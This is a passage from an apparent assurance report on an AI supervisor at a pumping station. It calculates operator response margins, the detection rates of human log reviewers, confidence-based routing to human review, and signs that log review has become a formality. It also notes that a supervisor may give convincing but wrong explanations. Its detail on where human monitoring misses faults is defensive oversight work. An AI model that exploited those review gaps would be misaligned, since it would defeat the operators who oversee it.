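Simple hardware has another advantage when the supplier updates the AI. Adelard warns that changing a model or its training data can alter the model's behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the change. The owner would therefore have to repeat the storm tests on the updated supervisor, but the evidence for the float switch would remain valid as long as the update did not affect the switch's independence.

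### Whether the operator has time

An alarm sounds when the water reaches 3.10 metres, and the tank overflows at 3.70. If *A* is the area of the tank's surface, *h* the height between alarm and overflow, and *Q* the amount by which inflow exceeds pumping, the time left is

*t* = *A* × *h* / *Q*

The tank has an area of 50 square metres, so the remaining 0.60 metres can hold 30 cubic metres. If water flows in 50 litres a second faster than the pumps remove it, the tank fills in 10 minutes.

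In drills, nearly all operators notice the alarm within two minutes, find the cause in another four and start the pumps by hand in one. The pumps need one more minute to stop the water rising. The total of eight minutes leaves a margin of two. In a heavier storm, with an excess of 100 litres a second, the tank would overflow after five minutes. The claim that operators can intervene in time therefore holds only up to an excess of 62.5 litres a second, and the case should include that limit.

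A readable record can shorten the search for the cause. The table compares this with changing the procedure so that operators start the pumps before looking for the cause.

| Procedure | Response time | Largest excess inflow the operator can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause from coded logs, then act | 8 minutes | 62.5 litres a second |
| Find the cause from readable entries in two minutes, then act | 6 minutes | 83 litres a second |
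| Start the pumps, then find the cause | 4 minutes | 125 litres a second |

In this example, changing the procedure helps more than improving the record. Adelard similarly separates controlling an error (preventing further harm) from explaining and correcting it, and only control has to happen before the tank overflows.

The audit trail can supply response times from real alarms, but most of these probably come from ordinary days, so simulator drills should include several alarms at once, a night shift and a supervisor that gives a convincing but wrong explanation. The owner should also use a response time that nearly all operators can meet, because many would take longer than the average.

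After an intervention, restarting the supervisor from a saved state may not solve the problem. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of 95 cases. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Operators should therefore keep the station on its older rules until someone has found the fault.

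### How many faults a reviewer finds

The supervisor makes 2,016 decisions a week. Suppose that 1 log entry in 1,000 is faulty, that a reviewer reads 500 entries chosen at random, and that the reviewer notices 60 per cent of the faults in the entries they read. The chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.60)^500 ≈ 26 per cent

A perfect reader would raise this only to 39 per cent, because most faulty entries are not in the sample. To reach 95 per cent, the original reviewer would have to read about 5,000 entries. If each entry is 150 words long, that would take 52 hours, compared with just over five hours for 500.

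A review that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence. It would happen 74 per cent of the time if 1 entry in 1,000 were faulty, and every time if there were no faults and no false alarms. A clean result after 5,000 entries would be much stronger evidence, because it would happen only 5 per cent of the time at the same fault rate.

Automatic checks change the result because software can examine every entry. Suppose half the faulty entries break a rule that software can test, such as a limit, a maximum age for readings or a required approval, and the software catches all of them.

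| Weekly review | Reading time | Average share of faults found | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads 500 random entries | 5 hours | 15% | 26% |
| Software checks all entries and person reads 500 | 5 hours | 57% | 69% |
| Person reads all 2,016 entries | 21 hours | 60% | 70% |

The software and a five-hour sample find almost as many faults as a person who reads everything. But the faults that the software misses, such as a sensible-looking target based on the wrong district's weather warning, may also be harder for people to notice. The owner should measure the reviewer's success on those faults separately, because the easier ones would inflate the average.

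These calculations also assume that faults occur independently. A faulty sensor could affect 200 entries in a row, which would make that fault easier to find, but reviewers would learn little from those entries about other kinds of fault. The sample should therefore include storms, shift changes and the days after a software update, as well as entries chosen at random.

### Choosing which decisions a person checks

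Owners could use reviewers' time more efficiently by giving them the decisions most likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *READY or Not*, using 16 AI systems and 750 medical audit cases. In one type of case, the AI had to search a patient's record and decide whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The AI also stated how confident it was. The method accepted answers above a chosen confidence level and sent the rest to a person.

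The researchers used half the cases to choose the confidence level for each system. They fixed that level before testing it on the other half, so that they could not adjust it to suit the test cases. The target was 76 per cent correct answers after human review, and a system passed only if the lower limit of its 95 per cent confidence interval met that target.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
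| Correct without human review, first half of cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated share correct after review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower limit of the estimate | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that would still meet the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review because its confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. If the method accepts a share *c* of answers, of which a share *a* are correct, and people resolve a share *h* of the others correctly, the overall reliability is

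*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

For Sonnet 5, about 84 per cent of the accepted answers were correct, so the calculation is 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 0.856.

The 0.90 success rate for human reviewers is an assumption, because no one reviewed the cases that the method sent to people. If reviewers succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, neither system would meet the target at the chosen confidence level. Even at the assumed rate, no amount of review could raise reliability above 90 per cent in this test. People missed many errors in the experiments on agents' records, so an owner should measure how often reviewers succeed before relying on a similar calculation.

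Some systems' confidence values were also of little use for choosing cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and the method could meet its selection target only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 needed review in 10.9 per cent of cases and reached an estimated 76.2 per cent, but it failed because the lower limit was 72.5 per cent.

Adelard warns against treating an AI's stated confidence as a probability. Chatrath and colleagues avoid this problem by using stated confidence only to rank cases, then testing the result on new ones. The pumping station's owner would have to repeat such a test with its own storms and operators. If the medical percentages applied there, people would review 113 of the 288 daily proposals with one system and 85 with the other. A reliability of 76 per cent would still be far too low without strict limits and independent protection.

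### Signs that log review has become a formality

Reviewers can sign every weekly report without finding anything useful. At the fault and detection rates invented for the station, ten reviews in a row would find nothing only about 5 per cent of the time. Such a run may mean the supervisor has improved, but the owner should also check whether the reviewers are still reading the entries.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
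|---|---|---|
| A reviewer signs off 500 full entries in 20 minutes | Software had already checked most fields | Ask what the reviewer read, and compare the time with a careful trial |
| Operators refuse fewer proposals each month | The supervisor makes fewer mistakes | Replay old and new proposals for an independent expert |
| Reviewers miss planted errors | The errors were unrealistic or unusually hard | Vary the errors and report results for each type |
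| Every report uses the same wording | The form allows only standard answers | Ask the reviewer to explain two entries from memory and two from the log |
| The sample rarely includes storms or night shifts | Few storms occurred | Compare the sample with the weather and shift records |
| The same fault returns after several reports | The repair needs new equipment | Find out who received the reports and whether they had authority to act |
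| Reviewers read only the AI's summary | The original entries are too long | Plant an error that appears in the original but not in the summary |

The owner should then correct the assurance case as well as the review. If planted errors show that the reviewer notices 10 per cent of faults instead of the assumed 60 per cent, the chance of finding at least one fault in a sample of 500 falls from 26 to 5 per cent. The case can no longer rely on that review to find faults, so the owner must strengthen other protections or restrict the supervisor until the review improves.
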